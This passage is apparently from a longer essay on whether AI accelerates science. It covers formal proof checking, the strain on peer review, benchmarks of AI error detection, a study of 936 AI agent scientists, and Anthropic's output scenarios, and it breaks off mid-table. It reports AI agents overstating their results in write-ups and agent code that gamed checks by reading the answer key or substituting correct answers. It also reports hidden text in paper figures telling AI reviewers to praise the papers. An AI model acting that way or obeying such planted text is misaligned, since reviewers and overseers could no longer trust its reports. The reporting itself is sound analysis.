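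Shortening the proof helps, but length is a poor measure of how easy it is to understand. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one. In *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, the mathematician Dehaye (2026) found that more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition had barely shortened it by 27 November. He thinks progress will now take a bigger mathematical idea, and says he still wouldn't call the proof elegant.

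How much a mathematician needs to understand the proof depends on what they want from the theorem. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding the proof. But anyone who wants to use Alpöge's and Claude's methods on another problem has to understand them. Alex Davies, also of Google DeepMind, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians understand them and choose the questions.

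Some mathematicians think that whoever publishes a proof should also explain it. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to say which steps are new and which are well known, and criticises OpenAI for not doing so. Four mathematicians (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026, *oai-math-revised*) invite volunteers to rewrite OpenAI's papers and complete their citations, which OpenAI left for others to do. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving academic credit for new and compelling explanations, as mathematicians have long done for new proofs. That seems sensible, since explanations are now scarcer than proofs.

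Somebody also has to notice which results are important, because a kernel checks a breakthrough the same way it checks a trivial lemma. The matrix multiplication paper contained a side result about how hard it is to tell whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that this result settled a question open since the 1970s, and that two outside mathematicians spotted it after OpenAI had missed it.

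### Evidence for the two views

Mathematics supports the verification view in two ways. It is the field where results are easiest to check, and it produced some of the most impressive AI results of 2026. Easy checking also seems to encourage adoption. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to check their own papers in Lean, which until recently took specialist skills.

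These results are hard to credit to wide adoption. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt each, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. A few people at two companies could produce all this without most mathematicians changing how they work. Alpöge's case gives the adoption view some support, because he is an expert who used AI unusually deeply. But few mathematicians could have guided Claude as well as he did, and even fewer had Anthropic's resources.

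However, mathematics and laboratory science differ in more than how easily results can be checked. Mathematicians need no samples, patients or equipment, so they would probably have gained more from AI even without Lean. They also use chatbots heavily relative to the size of their field. And AI companies have invested a lot of money in mathematics, partly because it is a good way to demonstrate their models. Automatic checking may itself explain some of that investment, since developers can train a model on millions of attempts if a computer can mark them.

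Timing is a bigger problem for a simple version of the verification view. Lean has existed since 2013, but for most of that time it had little effect on how fast mathematicians proved theorems. By 2026, AI had become able to write long formal proofs. Easy checking was valuable only once it was also easy to put an argument into a form the computer could check. A biologist who hopes for something like Lean in her own field would need both an easy way to check arguments and an easy way to put them into checkable form.

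There is only weak evidence so far that papers with Lean code are less likely to be retracted. OpenAI has retracted three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But about 55% of the October papers had none, so if retractions fell at random, there would be a 17% chance that all three lacked it. The evidence is even weaker if one error affected all three papers.

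Easier formalisation could also create new problems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. If nobody checks a library's definitions, any wrong ones could introduce errors into every later theorem that uses them.

### Software, algorithms and simulations

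Computers can also check some results in other computer-based work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve takes a problem written as code and a way to score solutions, generates many candidates, keeps the best and uses them to produce the next batch. It has helped design computer chips, improve the analysis of genomic data and solve open mathematical problems. It can run unattended because the computer scores the candidates, so the results depend on how closely the score matches what people want.

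| Type of work | What a computer can check cheaply | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | Whether each step follows | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Algorithm search | Whether answers are right on test cases, and how fast they come | Errors on other inputs, or slowness on other machines |
| Scientific software | Whether the code passes its tests | Mistakes that the tests don't cover |
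| Simulation | How well a design does in the simulation | Whether the simulation matches the real world |

Algorithm search comes closest to mathematics, because speed and correct answers are often exactly what the user wants. But a score can still mislead. For example, an algorithm that needs fewer multiplications may run more slowly on a real chip if it spends longer moving data.

Scientific software has a more basic problem, because few of the researchers O'Brien and colleagues studied mentioned writing automated tests. An agent could write the tests, but it might build its own misunderstandings into them.

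Simulations are riskier because a search tends to pick designs that the simulation overrates. Suppose a simulation's errors vary as much as the designs' real quality, and both follow a bell curve. On average, half of the winning design's apparent lead over a typical design will then be error. Searching 10,000 designs instead of 100 should find a better one, but half of its lead will still be error. Making the errors half as large would cut that share to 20%. So beyond a certain point, a scientist gains more from improving the simulation, which requires real-world measurements, than from running a bigger search. Google DeepMind treats AlphaEvolve's best materials as candidates that a laboratory still has to make and measure.

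## Can reviewers, or AI itself, check the growing output?

A computer can check a formal proof, but no program can certify that a paper about sleep or inflation draws the right conclusions from its data. Science relies on peer reviewers for that, other scientists who assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. If AI helps scientists write many more papers, reviewers will have to work longer, check each paper less carefully or get AI to help them.

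### How much can reviewers handle?

Ma argues that the effort of writing papers used to act as a filter, which AI has weakened without making papers much easier to check. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found signs of this change. After scientists apparently began using language models, they posted about a third more papers on arXiv, a preprint server mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. The increase was more than half on two other servers, for biology and the social sciences. Complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a worse chance in papers written with it. Reviewers can therefore no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of good science. AI may not have caused the whole increase, because the team inferred AI use from the wording of abstracts, and scientists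 may turn to AI when they already have several papers to write.

Ma gives a simple condition for peer review to keep working:

cost of checking one paper × number of papers ≤ total reviewing effort available.

Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers a year and each needs three reviewers for four hours each, or 12,000 hours in total. If its scientists can spare 15,000 hours, every paper gets a proper review. If the number of papers rises to 1,500, the field needs 18,000 hours, and reviewers have to check papers less thoroughly.

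If the additional papers come from new scientists who also review, reviewing capacity grows along with demand. A shortage of reviewers develops when each scientist writes more papers without reviewing more, and the results from Kusumegi et al. suggest that AI users do write more.

The pressure on reviewers is greatest in AI research itself. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) report that submissions to three leading AI conferences rose from 23,838 in 2023 to 45,354 in 2025, and they estimate almost 74,000 for 2026. They say they can't be sure how much of this growth is due to AI, and submissions were already growing before chatbots became popular. Some reviewers seem to be coping by using AI themselves. Jayaram and colleagues cite an analysis which found that AI had written 21% of the reviews for one of these conferences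 in full, against the conference's rules.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) expresses the same condition as a ratio, *verification pressure*, which is the checking that papers need divided by the checking that reviewers can do. In the example with 1,500 papers, the ratio is 18,000/15,000, or 1.2. Once it exceeds 1, reviewers can fully check only a share *q* of the papers. This share is 1 divided by the ratio, or 83% here. They have to judge the rest by signs that are easier to check, such as a small gain on a benchmark or mathematics that looks difficult.

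The paper also calculates the correlation that papers' scores would then have with their real merit. It is 1/√(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*), where *r* is the variance of the errors in quick judgements divided by the variance of real merit. If *r* is 1 and reviewers fully check half the papers, the correlation is 0.89. This is slightly too high, because the formula treats every score as a blend of a full check and a quick judgement. If reviewers fully checked half the papers and skimmed the other half, the correlation would be 1/√(1 + (1 − *q*)*r*), or 0.82.

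The model's more worrying result is that when reviewers check too few papers, an author who cares only about the score stops trying to be right. As checking declines, the author gains more from making a paper look good and less from making it right. A field could reach that point while its reputation was still high, since the reputation comes from older papers. This collapse follows only if reviewing capacity stays fixed and authors care only about scores, although You et al. call it a mathematical inevitability. The model also has reviewers choose papers to check at random, whereas real reviewers can look harder at suspicious ones.

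### Rules that limit submissions

In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting survey articles, which summarise other people's research, unless they had already passed peer review. Ma reports that AI had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. The rule reduces the work of arXiv's moderators but sends the same surveys to journals, so the total amount of checking falls only if some authors give up.

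STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to make submission more demanding for authors. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and the conference publishes every submission with its authors' names. An author must also explain each paper in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

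The video requirement is clever because making one takes little effort for someone who understands the paper and a lot for someone who doesn't, and a reviewer can watch it in minutes. It brings back some of the filter that Ma describes. But an author can clearly explain a proof that turns out to be wrong, so the video doesn't replace checking. Submissions also still rose. The conference's public list had 1,665 in November 2026, about twice as many as each of the two previous conferences received, though there might have been even more without the rules.

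### Making papers easier to check

Ma would rather reduce the work of checking each paper. Authors would publish each paper with a *blueprint*, a diagram that puts every claim, assumption and piece of evidence in its own box and uses links to show which boxes support which. The idea comes from mathematicians, who split a long proof into small statements before writing it in Lean. A reviewer could check one claim and its evidence without reading the whole paper, leave other claims to other people, and attach each objection to the claim it concerns. Software could also warn reviewers about claims that the author marked as supported but didn't link to any evidence.

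Making a blueprint takes expertise, because someone has to decide how to divide up the argument. If a blueprint takes the author ten hours and saves each careful reader two, it saves time overall only if the paper has more than five careful readers. Many papers probably have fewer, so blueprints look most useful for results that a whole field relies on.

Ma expects AI agents to do much of this work, which would save people effort but also let a careless author produce a convincing blueprint for a bad paper. Ma concedes that people could cheat this way and argues only that some inconsistencies would be easier to spot. Nobody has yet tested whether blueprints save reviewers time, and a blueprint can't show whether repeating an experiment would give the same result.

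### How many errors can AI find?

*The Verification Bottleneck*, a paper at a 2026 AI conference, states that current AI detects only 21% of errors in manuscripts. This figure is out of date. It comes from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, in which Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had admitted and that had led to a published correction or a retraction. Son and colleagues asked ten AI models to list the errors in each paper.

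Son and colleagues measured *recall*, the share of the known errors that a model finds, and *precision*, the share of the errors it reports that are real. The best model, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. It found about 19 of the 91 errors and raised roughly 15 false alarms for each error it found. Its true precision may have been higher, because they counted anything outside their list as a false alarm, although they thought it very unlikely that the models had found other real errors.

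Newer systems do much better. Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) on 29 errors from the same collection, all in the equations and proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. PAT divides a paper into parts, uses more computing power on the harder ones and combines the results. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors, while PAT, using the same model, found 89.7%, or 26 of the 29.

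The rise from 21% to 90% exaggerates the progress. The 21% covers all 91 errors, including duplicated images. With four attempts, o3 found none of the duplicated images but 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs. Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that they also graded answers more leniently. The papers and their corrections were already public, so Gemini could have been trained on some of them.

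Other researchers plant errors in sound papers so that they know what a checker should find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting something important. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used the same approach in eight subject areas, and *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers with one altered finding, result or conclusion in each.

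| Errors in the test | Best system | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 real errors of all kinds | OpenAI's o3 | 21% |
| 29 of those errors, in equations and proofs | Google's PAT | 90% |
| One planted error in each of 115 papers | ProReviewer, built on a small open model | 27% |
| Planted errors in eight subject areas | The best of several combinations of tool and model | 72% |
| 100 planted errors in psychology papers | GPT-5.5 | 71% |

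The share of errors an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on the model, and also on the instructions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a test with 357 errors planted in 30 papers, in which three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two weaker models found 12.1% of errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when asked to verify the paper. A journal that buys an AI reviewer because it has read that AI finds 70% of errors could therefore get one that finds far fewer.

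### False alarms

A checker's false alarms matter as well as its recall, because someone has to deal with them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and a checker flags 70 of those along with 90 of the 900 sound papers. Its precision is 70/160, or about 44%. This would still be useful, since reviewers could find most of the flawed papers by examining 160 instead of 1,000. But 30 of the 840 unflagged papers, or about 1 in 28, would still contain a serious error.

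Real tools produce long lists of comments rather than a single flag. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the errors Litvak planted in ten papers, but it made 512 comments on those papers. Many of the other comments may have been correct, since the papers presumably had faults of their own, but Litvak didn't check them. He also didn't check every planted error by hand, and he calls verification the bottleneck in his study.

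The model cost about 30 cents a paper. If a reviewer needs five minutes to assess each comment, 51 comments take more than four hours, as long as the whole review in the earlier example. The main burden of AI review could therefore be the time people spend deciding which comments to believe.

Authors can do this faster than reviewers because they know the paper. Google tested PAT on more than 4,700 papers at STOC and at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and gave it only to authors. Among those who answered a survey, 11.6% at STOC and 35.4% at ICML said it had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. One author reported a simple bug that the team had missed for months and that forced them to change seven or eight pages. Only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, yet over 90% found it helpful, which suggests that authors don't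 mind discarding bad comments about their own work. Only 857 people answered the survey, and those with good experiences may have been more likely to respond.

### When the checker shares the author's mistakes

A checker that makes the same mistakes as the author adds little. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in a set of papers, 60 of them slips and 40 from misunderstandings of the subject. A second copy of the system, acting as reviewer, finds 80% of the slips but none of the errors from misunderstandings, because it has the same misunderstandings. That leaves 52 errors. A third copy reduces them only to about 42. If the third checker were instead a different system without those misunderstandings, and it found 80% of the remaining errors, about 10 would be left.

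The errors that different AI models miss partly overlap. Litvak's best system found 71 of the 100 errors, and the eleven systems together found 93, so combining different models helps a lot. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. All eleven systems missed the same seven errors, but if they had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss even one of the 100 would have been less than 2%.

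Litvak had deleted something in all seven cases. In one paper, he removed a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took and every participant they excluded. A careful reviewer of the altered paper would ask whether the researchers had tried many analyses and reported only the best, but no AI system did.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that people can copy AI agents any number of times and that the copies reproduce the same systematic errors. Human reviewers also share errors, especially if they trained in the same field, but no two are identical. The paper introduces MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents. Torres reports that the journal draws each review panel from different model families where possible. This is sensible given Litvak's results, but it won't help with errors that all the models make.

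### Reading a paper and running its code

The largest test of AI agents as both authors and reviewers ended in November 2026. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the results. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues published them with all the data, code and reviews.

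Agents that read only the text were poor reviewers. In one test they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, even though these disclosed the weakness. The objection was therefore almost useless for telling faulty drafts from corrected ones.

Agents that ran the code did much better. One editor took 276 criticisms from AI reviewers, turned each into a short program and ran it on the study's data. Criticisms the reviewers had called major overturned the study's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and those they had called minor did so in 24 of 120. The reviewers often raised the right question, but they couldn't tell from the text which criticisms would overturn the conclusion.

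Looking at the code also exposed problems that a reader of the paper would never see. An agent serving as editor examined three submissions in 15 minutes and found a serious problem in each. In one, the program that was supposed to check answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The 1,408 AI reviews cost $52.65 in total, or less than four cents each.

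This success depended on all the experiments running on computers, which let an agent repeat any of them from the stored files. An agent reviewing a study of mice can rerun the statistics, but it can't tell whether someone mixed up the cages.

The agents were also much better at checking numbers than at interpreting them. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect, although the study might have been too small to find one. Some agents mistook thousands of errors from an overloaded server for a scientific result.

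Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human work but introduced far fewer new concepts. The claim about rigor needs qualifying because, according to Maier, the agents' overall advantage in a blind comparison with human preprints came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

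The lack of new ideas is clearer. In the agents' most popular area of research, 20% of their studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark or similar contribution, compared with 90% of human papers. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the human papers all came from major conferences, which favour new methods. But even a much smaller gap would mean these agents were more useful for checking research than for finding new directions.

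### Can AI tell a good idea from a bad one?

Reviewers also have to decide which work deserves attention. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, the survey in which scientists rated AI's hypotheses about their own work, compared 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists with ratings from AI models.

The models rated almost everything as fairly good, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Telling the models to use the extremes of the scale barely changed this. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. An editor who used such a model to screen out weak submissions would reject very few.

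The models also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. One model gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 and the human ones 4.36. The scientists' ratings did not support this preference. The same preference could also affect the study of 936 agents, in which two Gemini models judged novelty and put human papers only 0.39 points ahead on a ten-point scale. If the Gemini models also favoured AI work, the real gap was larger.

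When AI models propose hypotheses, they also rarely suggest that an expected effect doesn't exist. Scientists seldom do this, but every model did it even less often. In about 91% of the cases where scientists had proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did. These hypotheses matter because they show where a theory stops working.

The models that rated the hypotheses are fairly old, and some evidence suggests that training can help. The researchers trained a small open model on the scientists' preferences, and it predicted those preferences better than reviewers usually predict one another's. But the scientists preferred ideas that were familiar and likely to be true. A model trained on their preferences will favor such ideas too, and nobody has tested whether the ideas it rates highly turn out to be right.

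An AI reviewer can also avoid rejecting a claim by not deciding. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* describes a test in which some AI systems criticised scientific claims made by others. The critics often answered "uncertain", which kept them from being wrong but also kept many true claims from passing. A human expert still has to decide when an AI reviewer approves everything or is unsure about everything.

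### Can readers trust agents' reports?

Reviewers have more to check when AI agents describe their own work inaccurately. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated what they had done. Epoch AI could see this because it had the human method to compare with, which a reviewer of a truly new method would not have.

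Kirgis et al., in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that human scientists had studied but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those scientists rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the rejections show that working code and a complete paper don't guarantee that experts will accept a result.

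Agents don't always exaggerate. *NeuriCo* reports on 180 attempts by agents to carry out more than 60 machine learning ideas. They honestly reported when they had found nothing, but they couldn't judge the quality of research. Similarly, only 22.6% of the 936 agents' studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported, which would be surprising if the agents had been inventing successes. A reviewer can probably trust agents more about whether an experiment failed than about what its result means.

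### Using experts where they matter most

If experts can't check everything, AI can reduce the number of bad candidates they see, but it may also reject good ones. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of valid solutions that their AI filter may reject, to 5% for example, and then try to make it reject as many invalid ones as possible.

The OSVerify method splits checking into two tasks. One part of the system searches a solution for possible errors, first as a whole and then piece by piece. Another part decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. This works because judging a specific suspected error is easier than deciding whether a long argument contains any mistake.

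Let *p* be the share of candidates that are valid, *R* the share of invalid ones that the filter rejects and *F* the share of valid ones that it rejects by mistake. For every valid solution that gets through, experts have to review an average of

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *R*) / (*p*(1 − *F*))

solutions. Suppose 5% of candidates are valid. Without a filter, experts review 20 solutions for each valid one. The table shows what would happen with the rejection rates that Nie and colleagues measured on research-level mathematics, with *F* set at 5%.

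| Filter | Invalid solutions it rejects | Expert reviews per valid solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 20 |
| A model judges each solution 16 times and votes | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with extra training | 62.3% | 8.5 |

Averaged over three sets of problems, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than voting did, and extra training increased the reduction to 57%. OSVerify also caught a mistake that human readers and twelve rounds of review by other AI models had missed. The mistake was in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory question that had been open for over 50 years.

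Nie and colleagues chose the filter's strictness using the same solutions on which they report its performance, so the 5% limit in these results is not a guarantee. In a separate test, they set the strictness using 100 other solutions they knew were valid, allowing the filter to reject at most one. This gives 90% confidence that the filter will reject no more than 5% of new valid solutions, if those resemble the 100. On new problems, the filter rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones, while voting under the same rule rejected no invalid ones.

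This guarantee is useful, but it requires a set of known valid solutions that resemble the new ones. Mathematics competitions have many such solutions, while a field in which AI proposes unfamiliar kinds of ideas may have none. The filter could then reject the most original ideas without anyone noticing. Experts could guard against this by reviewing a small random sample of the rejected candidates.

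*The Verification Bottleneck* suggests other ways to decide what to check, including prediction markets, in which people bet on whether a claim will hold up. It also proposes giving each claim a status based on how thoroughly people have checked it. Even without additional reviewers, this would help readers see which results they still had to check themselves.

### Could AI review become better than human review?

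Human review is weak in some respects. Jayaram and colleagues say that reviewers rarely check STOC proofs in full, and the errors that Son and colleagues collected had all escaped the authors' notice and appeared in public papers. PAT found 26 of the 29 errors it was tested on, so it could add a lot even if human reviewers are better overall. Jayaram and colleagues are mostly at Google, which makes PAT. Neither they nor Litvak gave the same papers to human reviewers, so their results show that AI catches errors people miss, but we can't tell from them how many errors AI misses that people would catch.

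The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* argues that AI may become more rigorous than human reviewers because agents have time to check the data and code behind every claim. The study of 936 agents supports this for research done on computers. Most human reviewers don't rerun analyses, so an agent that does so for a few dollars would be a clear improvement.

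The same article warns that if thousands of agents search one public dataset for patterns, some will find impressive ones by chance, and rerunning the code will reproduce them. The article suggests publishing part of the data for exploration and keeping the rest private to test whatever the agents find. This would catch many false results that a reviewer couldn't, but someone has to collect enough data to hold some back, and each test makes the private data slightly less reliable for the next test.

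According to the same article, choosing which papers are worth reading may be the first part of the current system to fail. Better error detection won't solve that problem, because a paper can be correct but unimportant. Current models are also poor at judging ideas.

Authors will also try to fool AI reviewers if the reviews affect their careers. Torres reports that the researcher Nick Brown found hidden text in the figures of published papers instructing AI reviewers to assess the papers favourably. You and colleagues argue that AI should test a paper's evidence instead of imitating a human review or predicting its score. Brown's finding is a good reason to agree, because hidden text might lead a model to praise an analysis but won't change the results when someone reruns the code.

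## How much faster would science go if either limit were lifted?

Even if AI reviewers took over most of the checking, scientists would still have to run experiments, recruit patients and decide what to study. The benefit of lifting one limit depends on how much other work remains, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of that benefit.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 70 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 7 days and the other 30 days are unchanged, so the project takes 37 days, which is 2.7 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 30 days, so it can be at most 3.3 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

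If the scientist also spends 20 days checking the AI's work, the project takes 57 days and the speed-up falls to 1.75. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k* + *c*),

where *f* is the share of the original work that AI speeds up, *k* is how many times faster it makes that work, and *c* is the checking time as a share of the original project.

With 20 days of checking, an instant AI would raise the speed-up from 1.75 to 2.0. Halving the checking time instead would raise it to 2.1, even if the AI got no faster. The 20 days are hypothetical but not extreme. They use up about a third of the 63 days that AI saves, and in Google's survey, nearly half of the scientists who save time said checking takes more than a quarter of their saving.

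### More users or less checking?

The table shows average output across all scientists if only some of them use AI and each user gets the speed-up of 1.75. Average output before AI is set to 1.

| Share of scientists using AI | Output with checking | If everyone used AI | If checking took no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.19 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.38 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 90% | 1.68 | 1.75 | 2.53 |

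At 25% adoption, recruiting the remaining scientists helps more than removing the checking. The two help equally at about 44%, and above that, removing the checking helps more. At 90%, few scientists are left to recruit, while quicker checking would help everyone who already uses AI.

Scientists are unlikely to eliminate all the checking. If they halved it, the break-even point would rise to 67% adoption. At 90% adoption, halving the checking would still raise output to 2.01, compared with 1.75 from getting the remaining scientists to adopt AI.

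The table is based on the assumption that everyone who uses AI uses it for 70% of their work. Most scientists in rich countries already use AI, but most users use it for much less than that, so the bottom row fits these scientists less closely than it might appear.

### What the sum leaves out

Suppose 90% of scientists use AI, but only for work that used to take 35 of the 100 days, and they spend 10 days checking it. Average output is then 1.25 times what it would be without AI. Removing the checking would raise that to 1.41. If the same scientists instead used AI for work that used to take 70 days, and spent 20 days checking it, the figure would be 1.68. So the adoption view can still be right when nearly all scientists use AI, if they use it for only some of their work.

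That result assumes the additional work is as easy to check as the work scientists have already handed over, but they may well have started with the work that was easiest to check. If checking the second 35 days' worth took 25 days instead of 10, deeper use would raise output only to 1.35, less than it would reach if the work they already give to AI needed no checking. So which change helps more depends on how hard the remaining tasks are to check, and nobody has good data on that.

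The calculation also counts finished projects whether or not they are right. "Removing the checking" means making it effortless, as Lean nearly does for some proofs. A scientist who skips checking also finishes 2.7 projects in the time one used to take, rather than the 1.75 she would finish with checking. But if more than 35% of her unchecked projects are wrong, she produces fewer correct results than a colleague whose checks catch every error.

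Another assumption is that scientists can spend the time they save on the slow stages. They can't if the unchanged 30 days are microscope time and the microscope is already fully booked.

Finally, the calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. But a chemist who can run simulations faster might run more of them and do fewer experiments.

### When one kind of work can't replace another

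In economics, the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If σ is 0, every finding needs fixed amounts of each kind of work, as in the sum above. The higher σ is, the more easily scientists can reach the same result by doing more of the quick work and less of the slow work.

With two kinds of work and a fixed budget, output grows by a factor of

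(*s* × *r*^(1 − σ) + 1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where *s* is the share of the original cost that went on the work AI makes cheaper, and *r* is the new cost of that work as a fraction of the old. The table uses the earlier example, in which AI makes 70% of the work ten times cheaper, and leaves out checking.

| σ | Gain in output | Highest possible gain if AI's part were free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
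| 0.5 | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| 1 (the limit of the formula) | 5.0 | None |

A fairly small change in σ makes a big difference once AI becomes very cheap, so forecasts of faster science can differ widely even if the forecasters agree about what AI will be able to do.

The companies' own researchers raise this problem. Liao and colleagues, writing about ChatGPT, warn that productivity gains in only some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. Codreanu and colleagues similarly expect AI's effect to depend on how tasks rely on one another and on investment in removing new bottlenecks.

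On the verification view, other work is a very poor substitute for checking. That seems right for clinical trials, since proposing more drugs, however many, can't show that any one of them is safe. It is less true of early laboratory work, where good screening can replace many tests.

### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic used a model of this kind in November 2026 to estimate how much AI could increase scientific output. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic had already ranked research tasks by how well AI could do them, comparing tasks in pairs and scoring them much as chess players are rated. Its survey of scientists had five levels of AI involvement, from none to full automation, which stand for AI taking over 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the human hours. Anthropic used the ranking to match these levels to tasks.

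This gave the share of research hours that current AI could take over, which ranges from 27% to 52% across fields, with a median of 38%. An economic model converted these shares into output for a fixed research budget, accounting for the cost of the AI and for scientists moving their effort to the work AI can't do.

| Scenario | Statistics | Computer science | Laboratory fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
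| Everyone uses current AI wherever it can help | 2.02 | 1.96 | 1.41 in chemistry |
| AI takes over 75% of non-physical work | About 7 | About 8 | 2 to 3 |
| AI does all non-physical work | 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 | 3 to 4 |

The first row is close to a direct estimate of the gain expected under the adoption view, because it keeps AI as it is and changes only how much scientists use it. With complete adoption, output only about doubles in the fields that gain most. It rises by 35% in the arts, which involve little physical work but a lot of interpretation. Some of this gain has presumably already happened, since many scientists use AI for some of these tasks.

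According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, teaching, reviewing and other non-research tasks take up an estimated 63.4% of researchers' time in the dataset behind the study. That leaves under 15 hours for research in a 40-hour week, so the median of 38% comes to between five and six hours. 新智元 translates it into almost two days of a five-day week, which would be true only of someone who did nothing but research. The scientists in Google's survey already report saving nearly seven hours, although they may do more research than average or save time on other tasks too.

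The 16 in the last row is the cost of an hour of human work divided by the cost of having an agent do the same work. Anthropic assumed that a researcher costs $95 an hour, that an agent costs $30 an hour, and that the agent needs 0.2 hours to replace an hour of human work. Work that used to cost $95 therefore costs $6, or about a sixteenth as much. If AI cost half as much, the ceiling would double.

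The $6 covers only running the agent. If a researcher also spent 12 minutes checking each hour's worth of work that AI took over, that would add $19, raising the cost to $25 and lowering the ceiling from 16 to 3.8. Even three minutes of checking would lower it to about 9. The most dramatic scenario therefore depends on people checking almost nothing. That may be reasonable if AI can check its own work reliably, but it is a very strong assumption today.

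In agriculture, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science, physical tasks take up about 40% of research hours. If scientists couldn't substitute other work for these tasks, the gain could not exceed a factor of 2.5, however cheap AI became. Anthropic's figure of three to four must therefore assume some substitution. In the formula above, a σ of 0.5 gives 3.3. That much substitution is plausible if better analysis lets chemists learn more from each experiment, but a good part of the estimated gain comes from assuming it.

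Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) notes that the study's model doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or for the quality of the hypotheses. The study presents its results as scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts.

One of the study's side results may be more useful than the multiples. How well AI could do a task correlated at 0.78 with how well the task suits reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from their scores. A task suits this method when a computer can check or simulate the answers and give quick feedback. How easily answers can be checked therefore seems to affect what AI can learn to do, as well as how safely scientists can use it. But a language model produced most of the study's key ratings, so some of the correlation could come from that model's biases about what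 AI is good at.

### AI companies' own research

AI companies are a good place to see what happens after adoption, because their staff use agents heavily and can run most of their experiments on computers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examined the tasks that the company's own researchers gave to agents. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

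*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

An agent that succeeds at 46% of tasks saves a researcher less than 46% of her time, because she has to check its work. If a task would take her three hours, checking takes half an hour, and she does the task herself when the agent fails, she saves an average of about 53 minutes per task, or 29%.

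| Situation | Success rate | Researcher's average time | Speed-up |
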